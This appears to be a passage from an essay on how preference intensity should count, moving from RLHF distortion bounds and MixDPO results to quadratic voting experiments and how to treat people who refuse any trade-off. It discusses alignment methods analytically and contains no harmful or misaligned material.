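In the first population, people who prefer A choose it 73% of the time, and people who prefer B choose A 5% of the time. A therefore gets 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.458 of the choices. Although 60% of people prefer A, B wins and has the higher average utility. In the second population, the two rates are 95% and almost zero, so A wins with 57% of the choices, even though B's lead in average utility is 17 times as large as in the first.

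Once people choose the same option every time, caring more about it can't change their choices. If the 60% choose A more than five times out of six, which takes a gap of only about 1.6, A wins however much the other 40% care. A reward model fitted to the second population's choices would score A about 0.29 higher than the alternative.

If β is 30 and everyone gives the option they reject a utility of 0, the second population's utilities fall on the scale from 0 to 1. A's average utility is then 0.06 and B's is 0.40, so picking A gives people less than a sixth of the average utility they would get from B.

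### How bad it can get

Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The proof uses a minority with intense preferences. With β at 5, suppose 20% of people give one special option a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining 80% give the special option 0 and all the others 0.1. People's choices then split almost exactly 50 to 50 between any two options. Nobody can tell from the data which option is special, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

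Asking more people wouldn't help, but asking each person for several comparisons might. It would only help with a method that can favour an option that loses head to head against every alternative, a result voting theorists generally try to avoid.

| β | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A proposed alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best guarantee exactly. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. When β is large, the true figure for RLHF lies between roughly β and the upper limit.

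The limits for RLHF apply only if training can change the model freely. Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example in which β is 5 and there are three responses, a, b and c. For 97% of people, the utilities are 0.2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. For the other 3%, the utility is 1 for b and 0 for both a and c. The original model almost never produces c, so in practice training can only shift the model between a and b.

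People choose a over b 71% of the time. But suppose c appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as a or b. The reward model then learns mainly from how often a and b beat c. Because the 3% almost always choose b over c, b beats c 3.6% of the time, while a beats c 3.2% of the time. RLHF therefore favours b, although a's average utility is more than six times as high. So learning from choices can also give a small, intense minority far too much weight.

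These are worst cases, and they don't measure how much real assistants lose. They also put everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, which assumes an answer to the problem of how to compare utilities between people.

### MixDPO and the meaning of strength

*MixDPO* tries to bring preference strength into training. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, DPO minimises −log σ(βΔr), where σ is the logistic function and Δr is how much training has increased the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. DPO uses the same β for every comparison, whereas MixDPO averages σ(βΔr) over a distribution of β values that it learns during training.

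Imai, Heydari and colleagues tried log-normal and gamma shapes for this distribution on two small open models and three datasets. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes conversations about values and controversies. Community Alignment covers several cultures, but they used only the English part. Anthropic HH concerns helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each trained model's responses to 425 prompts with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

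| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

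The 11.2-point gain reported in the abstract comes from the gamma version on PRISM with Pythia. The same version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The log-normal version was never worse than DPO, but only one of its six gains was statistically significant. On PRISM with Pythia, both versions also did better than DPO when each demographic group counted equally, as measured by how much more probable they made chosen responses than rejected ones.

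The learned values of β quickly became more alike on Anthropic HH and stayed more varied on PRISM and Community Alignment. Imai, Heydari and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people's preferences vary more in strength on the latter two datasets. That is possible, but β measures how reliably choices follow the reward, and they describe it as "confidence, consistency, or decisiveness". An annotator who always picks the response with British spelling looks very decisive, but might not give up a minute of their time for it. A Morton opponent who would spend a year of weekends fighting the road might choose almost at random between two long responses about it because she struggles to read them in English.

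MixDPO also doesn't identify which comparisons reflect strong preferences. It learns a curve that fits the whole dataset better, but it uses the same distribution of β for every comparison, so its loss depends only on Δr. Two comparisons with the same Δr have the same influence on training, even if one annotator cared deeply and the other was bored.

MixDPO also fits a town like Morton poorly for a more basic reason. According to the paper's limitations section, it models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, so it assumes that everyone leans towards the same response, some more than others. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, MixDPO treats the 40% as less sensitive to A's quality rather than as people who wanted B.

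Asking annotators for graded answers is a more direct approach, and some evidence suggests that it changes what models learn. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings of model responses from 1,095 Americans and Germans and used them to train seven models. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings. Keeping every rating reduced it about 53% more than taking a majority vote on each response, though some of that difference may come from having around three times as many ratings to train on. But the annotators were rating how toxic a response was, and someone can call a response extremely toxic without much minding whether an assistant produces it.

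### The case for equal say

A defender of equal votes can accept that majority rule sometimes lowers average utility. The political theorist Henry Mayo held that a bare majority of lukewarm people should overrule a passionate minority of almost half. Kendall and Carey, who quote the passage, complain that his only justification was that such a split would hardly ever arise, except perhaps with "alienated or permanent" minorities. That exception matters because those minorities most need protection.

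A better argument for equal say is that strong feelings don't make a cause just. Kendall and Carey also quote an 1850 speech in which John C. Calhoun, a senator who defended slavery, warned that agitation against slavery would end in disunion. Slaveholders were a very intense minority, and giving their votes extra weight for intensity would have made a terrible wrong harder to end. Enslaved people had far more at stake but couldn't vote, so weighting votes by intensity would still have left out their views.

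Kendall and Carey themselves reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. The usual reason for letting the tired Mr. Smith choose the evening's entertainment is that he will otherwise join in grudgingly and spoil relations with the others. That reasoning rewards people for their ability to make trouble, so a Morton resident who is too ill or too polite to protest would get less weight than an equally distressed neighbour who protests loudly.

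Weighting also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a council adds up ratings from −10 to 10, and everyone's honest rating is 2 or −2. With 60 supporters and 40 opponents, the supporters win by 120 to 80. If the opponents all exaggerate and answer −10, they win by 400 to 120. If the supporters then all answer 10, they win by 600 to 400. Everyone has now given a dishonest rating, and the result depends only on how many people are on each side.

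A vote budget helps because exaggerating on one issue leaves fewer credits for the others. But it also allows collusion, a concern Robin Hanson raised in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose one resident cares only about the road and another only about the school, and each has 100 credits. If each votes only on their own issue, each issue gets 10 votes. If they agree to cast 7 votes each on both issues, using 98 credits each, each issue gets 14 votes. Well-organised groups could therefore gain influence without caring more than other people.

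The economist Tyler Cowen objected that quadratic voting would encourage groups with intense preferences and help them recruit and raise money. Posner, in *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, replied that majority rule shuts minorities out, which is why they so often turn to civil disobedience and protest marches. Both effects seem plausible. An existing group may calm down once it can win something, while a political entrepreneur looking for a new cause would have more reason to stir people up.

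### What happens when people can weight their votes

Casella and Sanchez tested two weighted voting systems on 647 Californians recruited online in May 2016. Each respondent said how they would vote on four proposals being prepared for the state ballot, then divided 100 points among the proposals by importance. The proposals covered bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public bonds.

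About half the participants then used storable votes, where each person could add one bonus vote to a proposal of their choice. The others used a simple form of quadratic voting. They could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each or one worth 2, so concentrating their votes reduced their total influence.

In the survey, both systems gave the same four results as majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random electorates from each group of respondents and tried several assumptions about how people would use their votes. They measured welfare by adding up the points that people on the winning side had given each proposal. On their scale, deciding by coin toss scores 0% and the best possible results score 100%.

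| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Electorates with at least one minority victory | 35% | 30% |
| Average welfare with majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Average welfare with the weighted system | 85% | 98% |
| Share of electorates with a minority victory in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% |

The columns come from different respondents, and majority voting left less room for improvement in the quadratic group, so they don't show which weighted system is better. When Casella and Sanchez combined the two groups and simulated how people would vote, average welfare was 97% with quadratic voting, 94% with storable votes and 89% with majority voting, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The measure also gives everyone the same 100 points, so it can't show when one person cares more than another about all four proposals.

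In the quadratic group, 40% of respondents chose the heaviest option, a single vote worth 2, more than the 24% for whom the theory recommended it. Quadratic voting worked better in the simulations when everyone also had an ordinary vote on each proposal, which suggests that adding a little weighted voting to equal votes may be safer than using weighted votes alone. In an earlier draft, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2018), Casella and Sanchez asked whether it is wise to overturn a majority for a small gain, given the established legitimacy of majority voting.

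Even if a weighted system works well in theory, the votes may not reflect how strongly people hold their views. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, argue that social and psychological forces may determine how many votes people cast. One person's votes almost never decide a large election, so the number they buy may depend more on duty, anger or pressure from friends than on what they stand to gain or lose.

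### Adding up people who refuse to trade

Weighting runs into its worst trouble with absolute commitments. Suppose a town of 100 people is deciding on a road. Sixty supporters each value it at +1, ten ordinary opponents value it at −1, and the other thirty refuse any trade. An analyst who wants a total has to give each refuser some number, −C. The total is

60 − 10 − 30C = 50 − 30C,

so the road goes ahead if C is below 5/3 and fails if C is above it. At 1.6 the total is +2, and at 1.7 it is −1. Nothing the refusers said could settle which is right, because they said only that no offer would be enough. If the analyst caps everyone's intensity at 1, the majority wins, and if the cap is 2, the refusers win.

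The result also depends on how many supporters claim an absolute commitment. If 20 supporters say they would accept no substitute for the road, the total becomes 30 − 10C, and C has to exceed 3 to stop the road. If 30 say so, the total is 20 whatever C is. Setting C to infinity doesn't help either, because it gives a single refuser a veto and produces no answer when both sides have refusers.

### Reporting, weighting and setting limits

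One response is to report intensity and leave the decision to somebody else. Kendall and Carey thought a political system should help each side anticipate how the other will react. A council that knew about Morton's families could look for another route before anyone voted, without deciding how many mild supporters equal one family. Reporting also suits a benchmark, which is meant to check whether a model describes a population accurately. If the benchmark gave intense respondents extra weight, it would reward a model for describing a population more intense than the real one.

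Decision-makers may ignore information about how strongly people hold their views. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave city councillors in Brisbane summaries of residents' views on ten issues, based on either quadratic surveys or ordinary rating scales. The councillors' votes tracked residents' views about equally closely in both cases, with slopes of 0.74 and 0.71. The pilot involved only about 26 councillors, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

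Weighting makes most sense when a system has to give everyone the same answer and nobody has an absolute commitment. Suppose most users slightly prefer an assistant that opens with a joke, while a few find it very upsetting. Most people lose almost nothing if the assistant leaves out the joke. Weighting also helps people who would otherwise lose every vote. Casella and Sanchez found that both of their systems spread victories more evenly when they weighted each person's wins by how much that person cared. A developer who wanted to weight views deliberately would need to measure intensity separately, because how much it affects ordinary choices depends on how consistently people choose and which responses they happen to compare.

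The third option is to treat some absolute commitments as limits. A council could rule out every route through the burial ground and let residents vote on the rest, without needing a value for C. People already treat many legal rights this way, although Posner and Weyl count judicially protected rights among the remedies that don't work as intended.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI systems to have limits that don't come from surveys. They argue that some common human values should not be matched at all. Where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done, for example, a model that matched local values would help people arrange bribes. People also tend to reward responses that agree with them, even when they say they want honesty. Kazeev and Phan would train models to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and would never relax these constraints for a better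 result. Within these constraints, they would let models present a range of reasonable views or adapt to a particular perspective.

The limits in Kazeev and Phan's floor would prevent a large group, or one with intense views, from getting a model to lie on its behalf. But somebody has to choose those limits, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge the objections that their floor lacks democratic legitimacy and reflects a particular culture. They also allow some compromise in practice. For instance, their model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

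Limits can also conflict. If a Morton mother whose child died in a slow ambulance is absolutely committed to building the road, and the only possible route crosses the graves, the council can't respect both her commitment and the families'. Doing nothing would give the families what they want, so it isn't neutral. The council has to judge which claim deserves protection, and it could reasonably ask whether it would protect any other family's graves in the same way. It can use the number of people who answer "never" to estimate how much conflict to expect, but not to decide whether they are right.
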